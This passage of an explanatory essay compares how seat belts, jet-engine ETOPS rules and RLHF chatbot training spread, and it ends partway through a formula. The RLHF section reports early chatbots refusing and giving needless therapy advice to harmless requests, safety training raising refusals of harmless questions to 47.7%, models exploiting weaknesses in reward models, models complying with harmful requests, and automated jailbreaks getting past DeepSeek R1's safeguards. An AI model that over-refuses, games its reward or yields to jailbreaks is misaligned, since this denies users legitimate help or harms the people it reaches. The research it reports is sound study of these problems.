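The people who still don't wear seat belts are the ones who need them most. In 2024 about 9% of front-seat occupants rode unbelted in the daytime, yet they made up 40% of those killed. Belts reduce deaths by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks, so if unbelted people crashed as often and as hard as everyone else, they would account for only 15 to 20% of deaths. The Transportation Research Board notes that people who refuse belts are also more likely to drink and speed.

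### Counting the lives saved

To estimate what all this achieved, Kahane began with recorded deaths and worked backwards. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in frontal collisions in 1999 cars. These cars have air bags, which cut such deaths by 25.3%, three-point belts, which cut them by 42%, and steering columns that give way when the driver hits them, which cut them by 12.1%. The model removes each technology in turn, starting with the newest:

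$$\frac{381}{1-0.253}\approx 510,\qquad \frac{510}{1-0.42}\approx 879,\qquad \frac{879}{1-0.121}=1{,}000$$

Of 1,000 drivers who would have died in cars without air bags, seat belts or improved steering columns, Kahane credits air bags with saving 129, belts with saving 369 and steering columns with saving 121.

Repeating this for every technology and year gives 613,501 lives saved in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, more than half. Dual master cylinders and front disc brakes together account for 18,350, or 3%.

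The order in which the model removes the technologies changes how many lives each is credited with saving, but not the total. In the example, removing only the belts and leaving the air bags would raise deaths from 381 to 657, a difference of 276 rather than 369. This is why Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2012 by Restraint Use and Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (2013) gives 12,174. The lower number is an estimate of how many more people would have died that year if nobody had buckled up. NHTSA estimated that another 3,031 people would have lived if everyone had.

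The yearly number of lives saved by all technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Kahane attributes this growth, the fastest in the whole period, to the belt laws. The belts were already in the cars, so millions of people could start using them almost at once, whereas a new device spreads only as old cars are replaced.

However, actual deaths in cars and light trucks rose in those four years, from 30,177 to 34,245. In the model, deaths without the safety technologies would have risen much more, from 34,935 to 45,461. Part of that 30% increase was probably a rebound from the economic slowdown of the early 1980s, when people drove less. But if newly belted drivers had taken more risks and survived the extra crashes, the model would have counted them as lives saved. Kahane acknowledges a related limit, that without these technologies the public might have demanded lower speed limits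 or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people. Neither problem seems likely to cancel an effect this large, but 613,501 is still an estimate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the technologies.

### Why a cheap fix took so long

Early belts were unpleasant to use. Consumers Union, which tests products for buyers, found that all 39 brands it tried in 1956 could stain clothes. Two thirds also failed minimum performance standards, so some of the public's distrust was reasonable, but other fears were not. Many people thought it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash, although ejection more than doubled the risk of serious injury. They also worried about being trapped in a burning or sinking car, but only about 0.5% of crashes with injuries involved fire or water.

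Fastening even a comfortable belt takes a small effort on every trip, and the benefit almost never comes. In 1960 about 4.3 people died in cars and light trucks for every 100 million miles travelled. For a car that covers 10,000 miles a year in two trips a day, a 27% reduction in that risk prevents one death in roughly 8,700 years of driving, or six million trips. If fastening a belt takes two seconds, each life saved requires about 3,500 hours of buckling, which is well worth the time for society. But no driver makes six million trips, so belts had the usual handicap of Rogers's preventive innovations.

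Carmakers had their own reason to be wary of promoting belts. GM's executives feared that any mention of crashes would take the fun out of driving and hurt the whole industry's sales. GM's safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that it would be unethical to recommend belts until more was known about the injuries they might cause. Part of the evidence came from researchers who strapped drugged dogs into window-washers' belts and dropped them in a cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry never published it. Ronan also repeats an account by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a fierce critic of GM, that GM executives pressed Ford to end its 1956 campaign. Whether or not that happened, GM's worry made commercial sense, because a company that advertises safer cars may win some customers from its rivals but also reminds the rivals' other customers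 that cars kill people.

### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier and publishing the results so that buyers could compare models. Carmakers then voluntarily made changes to protect belted occupants better in these tests. Kahane found these changes in 24% of new cars in 1982 and 97% in 1986. The formula used for disc brakes gives an adoption time of 3.8 years, shorter than for the discs themselves. Kahane also found that the changes saved lives in cars, though NHTSA could not detect the same benefit in light trucks.

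In 1982 only 11% of drivers wore belts, so most customers could not benefit from a change that protected only belted people. The makers were probably responding more to the published scores than to the safety their customers would get. They may have hoped that good scores would attract buyers, or feared that bad ones would bring embarrassment and new rules. The adoption figures alone do not show which motive was at work, or how much extra anyone paid for a better score.

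Safety ratings weaken the claim that safety never sells, as do the Ford customers who ordered belts in 1956. Ratings did not make belts an improvement to the product, though. Some engineers claimed that belts reduced fatigue and helped drivers keep control on rough roads, but most people found them a nuisance. Ratings changed the calculation for carmakers, because a safer design could now earn a visible score before anyone crashed.

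Carmakers have since had reasons to encourage seat belt use too. Ford introduced a stronger belt reminder in some 2000 models and extended it to all its vehicles by 2002, while the law still barred NHTSA from requiring a chime longer than eight seconds. If the driver is unbelted after about a minute, the system chimes and flashes for six seconds, pauses for thirty, and repeats this for up to five minutes. In Europe, the Transportation Research Board reports, the crash-test programme Euro NCAP gave cars extra points for effective reminders, so a carmaker could improve its rating by installing them.

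## Jet engines and the rules for twin-engine ocean flights

Airlines replaced propeller planes with jets mainly because jets flew faster and spent less time in the workshop. Jet engines also failed less often, which makes them a bundled fix. From 1985, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the aircraft industry an extra incentive by letting airlines fly twin-engine planes on ocean routes, where they could make money, if the engines had a good enough record. No such rule had rewarded carmakers for selling disc brakes, another bundled fix.

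### Why airlines bought jets

Piston engines often failed on long flights. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of twin-engine ocean flying, reports that in 1952 they failed on average once every 4,000 hours. One Lockheed Constellation had five engine failures on a single round trip across the North Atlantic. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*, one of the Boeing Stratocruiser's four engines failed so often that people called the plane a "trimotor", and three Stratocruisers had to land in the water because of engine and propeller problems. More powerful piston engines failed more often, so designers could not solve the problem by fitting fewer, larger ones.

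A jet engine runs more smoothly than a piston engine and has fewer moving parts to wear out. In 1958 the FAA required airlines to overhaul jet engines every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 every 8,000. *American Airlines Experience With Turbojet/Turbofan Engines* reports that the overhaul interval for the airline's first jet engines rose from 800 to 2,100 hours within a few years. Those engines had already seen long service in military aircraft, so taxpayers had paid to find many of their faults. The newer turbofans, which ran hotter and produced more thrust, had new problems.

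Boeing and Pan Am advertised the 707's speed, promising Paris-bound passengers "only seven hours to brush up on your French". Jets also cruised above the bad weather that propeller planes flew through. More powerful jet engines were no less reliable, so manufacturers could build much larger planes.

The accident rate fell as the number of jet flights rose. One expert had predicted 10,000 deaths a year by the end of the century, assuming that the rate would stay the same while traffic grew. The first jetliner, the de Havilland Comet, did however suffer a series of crashes, largely from metal fatigue.

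### How reliable the first jets were

The usual measure of engine reliability is the *in-flight shutdown rate*, the number of shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours. One failure every 4,000 hours is a rate of 0.25. AirlineRatings, a trade site, gives a rate of 0.9 for early jets, which would mean they failed more than three times as often as the piston engines they replaced. It does not give a source or date for the figure.

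Boeing's sales figures for its three-engine 727, which DeSantis quotes, point the other way. They put the chance of an engine shutdown at 1 in 450 for the piston-engine DC-6, 1 in 1,200 for the 707 and an expected 1 in 1,600 for the 727. DeSantis does not say whether this is per hour or per flight, but the figures seem to describe a whole aircraft. Boeing put the chance of two 727 engines shutting down independently at 1 in 7.7 million, which is what one gets if each of the three has a 1 in 4,800 chance:

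$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{4{,}800}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{7.7 \text{ million}}$$

The rate also works out to 1 in 4,800 for each of the 707's four engines, and 1 in 1,800 for each of the DC-6's. If the unit is an hour, each engine had about 0.21 shutdowns per 1,000 hours on the jets and 0.56 on the DC-6. A whole 707 would then have had 0.83 per 1,000 hours, which is close to the AirlineRatings figure. AirlineRatings may have mistaken the rate for a whole four-engine plane for the rate per engine, but that is only a guess. Still, the first jet engines were probably at least a little more reliable than piston engines, and most of the improvement came later.

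### The 60-minute rule

In 1953, American regulators barred planes with fewer than four engines from any route that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. The rule had little effect on airlines at first, because two-engine propeller planes lacked the range for ocean routes. Regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964.

The rule became expensive once Airbus and Boeing built twin-engine jets that could cross an ocean. Flying 370 passengers from St. Louis to Paris on a 747 cost $56,000, while flying 190 passengers on a twin-engine 767 cost $30,000. The 767 cost slightly more per seat, but an airline had to fill only about half as many seats, so it could make money on routes with too few passengers for a 747.

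When Boeing asked for a change to the rules in 1980, FAA head Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it. Helms later explained that he was more concerned about the demands on the remaining engine after a failure than about engine reliability. A plane that loses an engine has to fly lower, where ice can build up on it, and the remaining engine must then keep the plane in the air, melt the ice and power the controls and electronics. Boeing responded by adding a fourth electrical generator and a system that could hold back a fire in the cargo hold until the plane landed. Helms had reportedly dropped his opposition by the time he left the FAA in January 1984.

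### The chance of losing both engines

Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a given engine shuts down in an hour, and $T$ the number of hours it takes to reach an airport on the other one. The chance that either engine stops in a given hour is about $2\lambda$, and the chance that the remaining engine also stops before landing is about $\lambda T$. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product:

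$$P \approx 2\lambda^2 T \text{ per hour of flight}$$

For the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour diversion, this is $2 \times 0.00025^2 = 1.25 \times 10^{-7}$, or once in 8 million flight hours, which matches DeSantis's figure. In a fleet of 200 planes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, one plane would lose both engines every 16 years.

Because the rate is squared, halving the rate makes a double failure a quarter as likely, while doubling the diversion time makes one only twice as likely. The table applies the formula to the limits the FAA later set.

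| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Time to an airport | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (piston engines in 1952) | 1 hour | 8 million |
| 0.05 (limit for 120 minutes) | 2 hours | 100 million |
| 0.02 (limit for 180 minutes) | 3 hours | 417 million |
| 0.01 (limit beyond 180 minutes) | 4 hours | 1.25 billion |

These figures overstate the risk in one way, because they treat every hour as if the plane were at its farthest point from an airport. Engines also fail less often in cruise than around take-off. By 1987, one General Electric engine model used on the 767 had shut down 27 times, but never while the plane was more than an hour from an airport.

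The assumption that the engines fail independently is more troubling. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion mistake, and both engines stopped. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it on a former air base. A month later, both engines of a United 767 overheated in a thunderstorm, and the crew had to shut down and restart both. Dick Taylor, the Boeing vice president who led the campaign to change the rule, pointed out that running out of fuel stops every engine, whether a plane has two or four. That is a fair defence of twins, but it also means better engines reduce only part of the risk.

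### ETOPS in steps

*ETOPS* is the set of rules that allows a twin-engine airliner to fly more than 60 minutes from an airport. The first flight under these rules, from Boston to Paris in February 1985, went up to 75 minutes from an airport. It burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, compared with 17,000 for the three-engine plane that usually flew the route.

In June 1985 the FAA published conditions for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service and a shutdown rate of about 0.05. The plane's other essential systems had to keep working on one engine. The airline needed a year's experience flying that combination and had to show that it could maintain it. Boeing's data showed that existing engines could already achieve 0.05, so this first step largely rewarded progress the industry had already made.

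In December 1988 the FAA allowed flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, which opened the route from the mainland to Hawaii. It also lowered the maximum engine shutdown rate to 0.02 and required airlines to fly under the 120-minute rules for a year first. American Airlines qualified in 1989 with a rate of 0.019 on one version of the 767 and no shutdowns on the other.

The FAA keeps checking the shutdown record after it gives permission. According to FAA (2007), the final rule that wrote ETOPS into federal regulations, the agency divides a fleet's engine shutdowns over the past 12 months by its engine-hours. If the worldwide rate for a type of aircraft exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the makers what they are doing about it and can order repairs or withdraw approval.

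Airlines worried that they could lose their permission through bad luck. A fleet of 100 twins flying 10 hours a day logs 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten exceeds the limit after one shutdown and stays above it for a year. The FAA therefore does not revoke permission for a high rate alone. The airline must investigate each shutdown. If the FAA finds a common cause, or a fault in how the airline runs its programme, it may revoke the permission or require the airline to stay closer to airports.

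Robert Simpson and Raymond Ausrotas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the FAA had commissioned to review the conditions, complained in 1987 that the agency had not clearly stated how it assessed the risk. The FAA measured diversions in still air, although a headwind could make one 20% longer, and the fire suppression might run out before the plane landed. It also did not require airlines to practise a diversion on one engine, so the first real test might take place with passengers on board. A pilots' union asked for the report, but the agency resisted and released it only a year later.

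### How reliability began to earn money

ETOPS was voluntary, unlike the mandates for seat belts and dual master cylinders. An airline could keep its twin-engine planes within 60 minutes of an airport or buy planes with more engines. To fly twin-engine planes across an ocean, it had to prove they were reliable, and each improvement in the reliability record could open more routes.

Engine makers soon learned that an engine's service record affected its sales. The Australian airline Qantas bought engines from General Electric instead of Pratt & Whitney because the Pratt & Whitney model had not yet flown enough hours to qualify for ETOPS. Pratt & Whitney began urging airlines to look for the frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts that had caused shutdowns on ETOPS planes.

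Boeing had even more at stake with the 777, a large twin launched in 1990. Under the existing rules, airlines would have had to wait two years or more before flying it up to 180 minutes from an airport, while they could fly the rival four-engine Airbus A340 across the Pacific on delivery. Boeing persuaded the FAA to accept tests in place of years in service. It built a $370 million laboratory, ran an engine through 3,000 cycles to simulate years of use, and flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine. Until then, the regulations had required only that a shutdown not endanger the flight, so engineers had not always made preventing shutdowns a priority.

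A United Airlines pilot who followed the issue for his union called the plan "a pure marketing ploy". It probably was a marketing plan, but it also gave Boeing a reason to find faults before the plane carried passengers. The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes in May 1995. In 2003, a United 777 lost the use of one engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

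Long Pacific routes depended on the airfield at Midway Atoll. When the company running it began losing money, Boeing paid subsidies for nearly five years to keep the airfield open. A Delta 747 with a cracked windshield landed there in 2011, although it had four engines and was exempt from the ETOPS rules.

### How much of the improvement came from ETOPS

ETOPS flights increased from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, according to the FAA, the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The agency had once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but rates later fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design changes and maintenance programmes that the makers introduced to keep their fleets below the ETOPS limits. AirlineRatings gives a rate of 0.001 for the General Electric GE90, an engine used on the 777.

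DeSantis attributes the success to a technically capable regulator that refused to simply exempt twin-engine jets, and to manufacturers with a strong interest in safety. A crash can ruin an aircraft maker, as McDonnell Douglas found after one of its DC-10s lost an engine in Chicago in 1979 and 273 people died. Pilots also pressed for safeguards, and engineers knew from earlier engines which faults to look for. DeSantis relies heavily on a Boeing insider's book for the history of the 777, so he may be a little generous to the company. He concludes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That depends on what one counts, since he leaves out a 777 that crashed short of a London runway in 2008 after ice blocked part of its fuel system.

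We can't compare these engines with a group developed without ETOPS. If the first jets had a shutdown rate of about 0.21, engines had already become four times as reliable by 1985, and they might have kept improving anyway. Shutdowns were also expensive regardless of ETOPS. Airline staff at a seminar around 1991 put the average cost of one at $850,000, more than the roughly $639,000 an airline earned from a typical plane in a year.

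But airlines had underestimated how much money reliability could save them. The stricter maintenance under ETOPS brought savings they had not expected, and United greatly reduced shutdowns on its four-engine 747s by applying ETOPS practices that no rule required on those planes. ETOPS seems to have made airlines try methods that were worth using anyway, much as corn farmers had to plant hybrid seed before they believed in it. ETOPS probably did improve reliability, but the fall in the shutdown rate after 1985 is only an upper limit on its effect, since other causes may have contributed.

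### The same equipment without the reward

Fire suppression is a more direct test of what the reward did. A cargo fire is just as dangerous on a plane with four engines as on one with two. The FAA puts the historical rate of cargo fires at about one per 10 million flight hours, roughly 40 times the double engine failure rate in the table for twins at the 180-minute limit.

Boeing itself had proposed fire suppression that would last for a whole diversion, because it helped twin-engine planes gain access to ocean routes. Upgrading a 767 to three hours of protection cost about $20,000. Planes with three or four engines could already fly those routes, and in 2003 many 747s still had only 90 minutes of protection.

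The 2007 rule extended the requirement to passenger planes with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. The FAA estimated the cost at about $76,000 a plane. Most objections to the rule as a whole came from companies that operated or built these planes and from charter and business-jet operators. Many of them said 35 years of safe flying showed the rule was unnecessary. The FAA gave airlines six years to install the equipment, and some asked for eight. It exempted cargo planes with more than two engines because it could not justify the cost.

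Some of this difference may come from the higher price and the difficulty of refitting old planes. Still, the manufacturer of the twin-engine planes had offered the equipment without being asked, while airlines with larger planes resisted it when it brought them no new routes.

Airlines also resisted passenger recovery plans, which set out how to shelter passengers stranded at a remote airport and bring them home. The FAA expected a plan to cost only $7,500 to write and $3,000 a year to maintain. It first proposed requiring plans for every diversion airport used by American airlines flying abroad. After complaints, it limited the requirement to polar flights and ETOPS flights more than 180 minutes from an airport, and exempted cargo operators.

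The FAA also dropped a proposal to require ETOPS maintenance on planes with three or four engines. The cargo airline FedEx had estimated that setting up the programme would cost it $17 million, which suggests that the savings United found were not obvious to every airline.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

The 787 entered service in 2011 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. To save weight, Boeing had given it lithium-ion batteries, a type the company had never used on a jet. A traditional nickel-cadmium battery would have added 200 pounds but was less likely to overheat uncontrollably. When the FAA set special conditions for the new batteries in 2007, the pilots' union asked the agency to ensure that crews could put out a battery fire and that no toxic gas could enter the cabin. The FAA decided that its conditions already covered both requests.

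In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan. Regulators grounded all 50 of the 787s in service. When flights resumed in April, investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed, but Boeing had separated the battery cells better and enclosed them in a steel box with a vent to the outside.

DeSantis argues that the FAA should have treated the batteries as it had treated the first 767s, by requiring them to build up a record on flights close to airports. ETOPS had given Boeing a strong reason to prove that the 787's engines were reliable, but its central measure, the engine shutdown rate, did not cover battery fires. For the batteries, the commercial reward came from saving weight, which favoured the riskier type. After the grounding, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries instead of lithium-ion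 for its own new twin, the A350.

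## Human feedback training, which made chatbots more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to give AI systems goals that people find hard to write down. About six years later, though no law required it, most leading developers used RLHF to turn language models (programs that continue a text one piece at a time) into chatbots that customers would pay for. RLHF improved both safety and usefulness, but it improved usefulness much more. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, though users value those refusals much less than the added usefulness.

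### From video clips to written answers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Writing the rule that sets the reward is easy for a video game with a score, but hard for a robot that should scramble an egg. Under a badly written rule, a program can earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to concerns that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours, and proposed learning the reward from people instead. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one.

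A second program, the *reward model*, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. If clips A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B-r_A}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The first program then practised earning high scores while people continued to compare new clips, which kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

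Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, the main language model of the company OpenAI. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. OpenAI retrained it in three steps:

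1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote prompts and good answers to them, and also answered some prompts from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.
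3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and the old model give to the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 100 times as likely loses $4.6\beta$. Without the penalty, the model could more easily find strange answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT.

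### A better product for under 2% more computing

Contractors compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's on requests from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when OpenAI put examples of well-followed instructions before each request, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

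Most of the test requests came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results changed little on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. The first step of the retraining took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60:

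$$\frac{4.9+60}{3{,}640} \approx 1.8\%$$

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that a developer would have needed more than 3,900 times as much computing to get the same improvement in following instructions by training a larger model. InstructGPT had not improved on many standard tests of language ability, so the gain was large but confined to certain tasks. They estimated that the retraining used only 0.31% as much computing as the original training, which is lower than OpenAI's figures imply. Neither estimate includes the contractors' wages, but both show that the retraining took little computing, and the retrained model cost no more to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

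OpenAI paid for the retraining, and customers could see the benefit in the first answer they received.

### Smaller gains in safety

InstructGPT's safety improved less than its usefulness. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

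The largest safety gain was in accuracy. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This gain also improves the product, since businesses don't want invented facts in their summaries.

OpenAI's instructions to its contractors explain some of this pattern. When producing training data, contractors were to put helpfulness first, even if a user asked for something harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user said, even when that could cause real-world harm. Following instructions more closely protects well-meaning users from misunderstandings, but it also makes the model more useful to people with bad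 intentions.

### How quickly other developers followed

Ouyang and colleagues worried about adoption from the start. Their first attempts lowered GPT-3's scores on several tests of reading, reasoning and translation, an example of an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on two reading tests. They argued that a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models, and that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

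RLHF had a low alignment tax and spread fast. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default language model for customers in January 2022. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, described its own version that April. Google also published a paper that year on its chatbot LaMDA, which learned from human ratings but without reinforcement learning. More models trained with RLHF followed: the research chatbot Sparrow from Google's sister company DeepMind in September, OpenAI's ChatGPT in November, and Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023.

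RLHF took nearly five years to reach a product and about 18 months more to spread to the main competitors. These dates mark each company's first use, not the share of new models that used RLHF, so they do not give a 10%-to-90% adoption time. But RLHF almost certainly spread faster than disc brakes, which took about seven years to go from 10% to 90%. It was also easier to adopt, because an AI developer could read a rival's paper and hire contractors, while a carmaker had to redesign the brakes of each model.

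### Refusals

Anthropic's version added training to turn down harmful requests, which InstructGPT lacked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to get it to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer, which the training then discouraged.

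Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Random guessing would be right half the time, so these models were systematically favouring the wrong answers.

Early in the project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question. They recommended therapy if a user expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this "greatly limited these models' utility" and traced it to the data. The models had learned from it what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a harmful request. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough to earn a high score, and was much easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

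Refusals therefore make a chatbot safer with almost no benefit to the person using it. When a chatbot refuses to help with a bank robbery, it is less useful to the person asking, and the bank benefits. Some customers, such as a shop that doesn't want its chatbot to insult people, will pay for refusals, but they are paying for the safety itself. Ordinary users mostly notice refusals when the model wrongly turns down a harmless request.

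Anthropic and other developers trained their models to refuse harmful requests anyway. That is better evidence of concern for safety than their use of RLHF as a whole, though fear of bad publicity could also explain it. Some developers also put in more effort than others. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its R1 model, released in January 2025, a final stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, but *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) cites a test in which automatically generated attacks got past R1's safeguards every time.

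### Measuring the alignment tax

Whether RLHF reduces a model's abilities depends partly on the model's size. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest alignment methods did not reduce the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests after training, declines the researchers called severe "alignment taxes". The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions asked without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with them. RLHF also made large models slightly better at programming, although adding a suitable prompt to an ordinary programming model helped a little more.

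One possible reason is that the workers had mostly compared answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, so their feedback may have suited large models better. The tests measured helpfulness and harmlessness training together, so they do not show that training the models to refuse requests left performance undiminished. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, and some people argue that alignment improves performance in general (a "negative alignment tax").

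Researchers have since measured the tax of safety training more directly, by starting with a model that already follows instructions and training it only to be safer. Sun and colleagues, who define the tax as a drop in test scores, did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, from 71.1 to 70.0 after one stage of safety training and 69.0 after two. But its score for following instructions, which is part of what makes a chatbot useful, fell from 67.3 to 57.1 and then to 43.3. With their method of protecting general abilities, the instruction score after both stages was 57.7 instead of 43.3. The method raised two of the four safety scores and lowered the other two, which left the average almost unchanged.

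The tax can be larger in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one with long reasoning and one with a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

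| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The long examples removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. With a second reasoning model, the long examples lowered accuracy on the science test by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

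These figures probably overstate what a large developer would lose. The safety training with short refusals took ten minutes on eight processors and came after the reasoning training had ended, whereas DeepSeek kept refining R1's reasoning during its final stage. The measure of harm is also broad, since one question that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word. Still, the rise in harmful answers after reasoning training does not seem to be limited to their models. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses at least as bad as those of other models.

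Researchers have tried several ways to lower this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to write better safety examples with the help of a reasoning model, and to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. A newer method, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, developed, changes the direction of each training step. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. If the two conflict, so that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, the method replaces $g_s$ with

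$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (1,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, the result is $(1,0)$. The step still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning.

An earlier method raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 44.0 to 82.8 but lowered its general ability score from 65.5 to 61.5. SAVeR² raised the same model's safety score to 92.8 and lowered its general ability score only to 64.8. On a model twice that size, SAVeR² raised general ability slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8.

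But the tests of general ability did not count refusals. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. After SAVeR², it refused 47.7%. Training it on harmless examples as well reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The matching safety scores suggest that the version that kept its general ability at 64.8 was the one that refused 47.7% of these requests. Its tax was less than one point by the usual formula, but a customer who was refused an answer to a harmless question about poisons might well have switched to another chatbot.

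### What preference scores measure

OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by how often people preferred its answers. Many developers treat such preferences as a measure of alignment, but people also prefer answers from a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far measures of alignment and ability overlap. They use the title term to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

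Ren and colleagues describe arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability. One side holds that making a system capable is different from making it possible to direct, and that a very capable system that misreads its instructions could do great damage. The other side replies that people's preferences in practice concern tasks like summarising and completing code, so training on them produces "business alignment", a model that is good at paid work. Ren and colleagues thought arguments like these were too unreliable to settle the question, so they measured how much alignment and capability overlap.

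The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so it works fairly well as a measure of general ability.

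They then compared each model's rank on general ability with its rank on a safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

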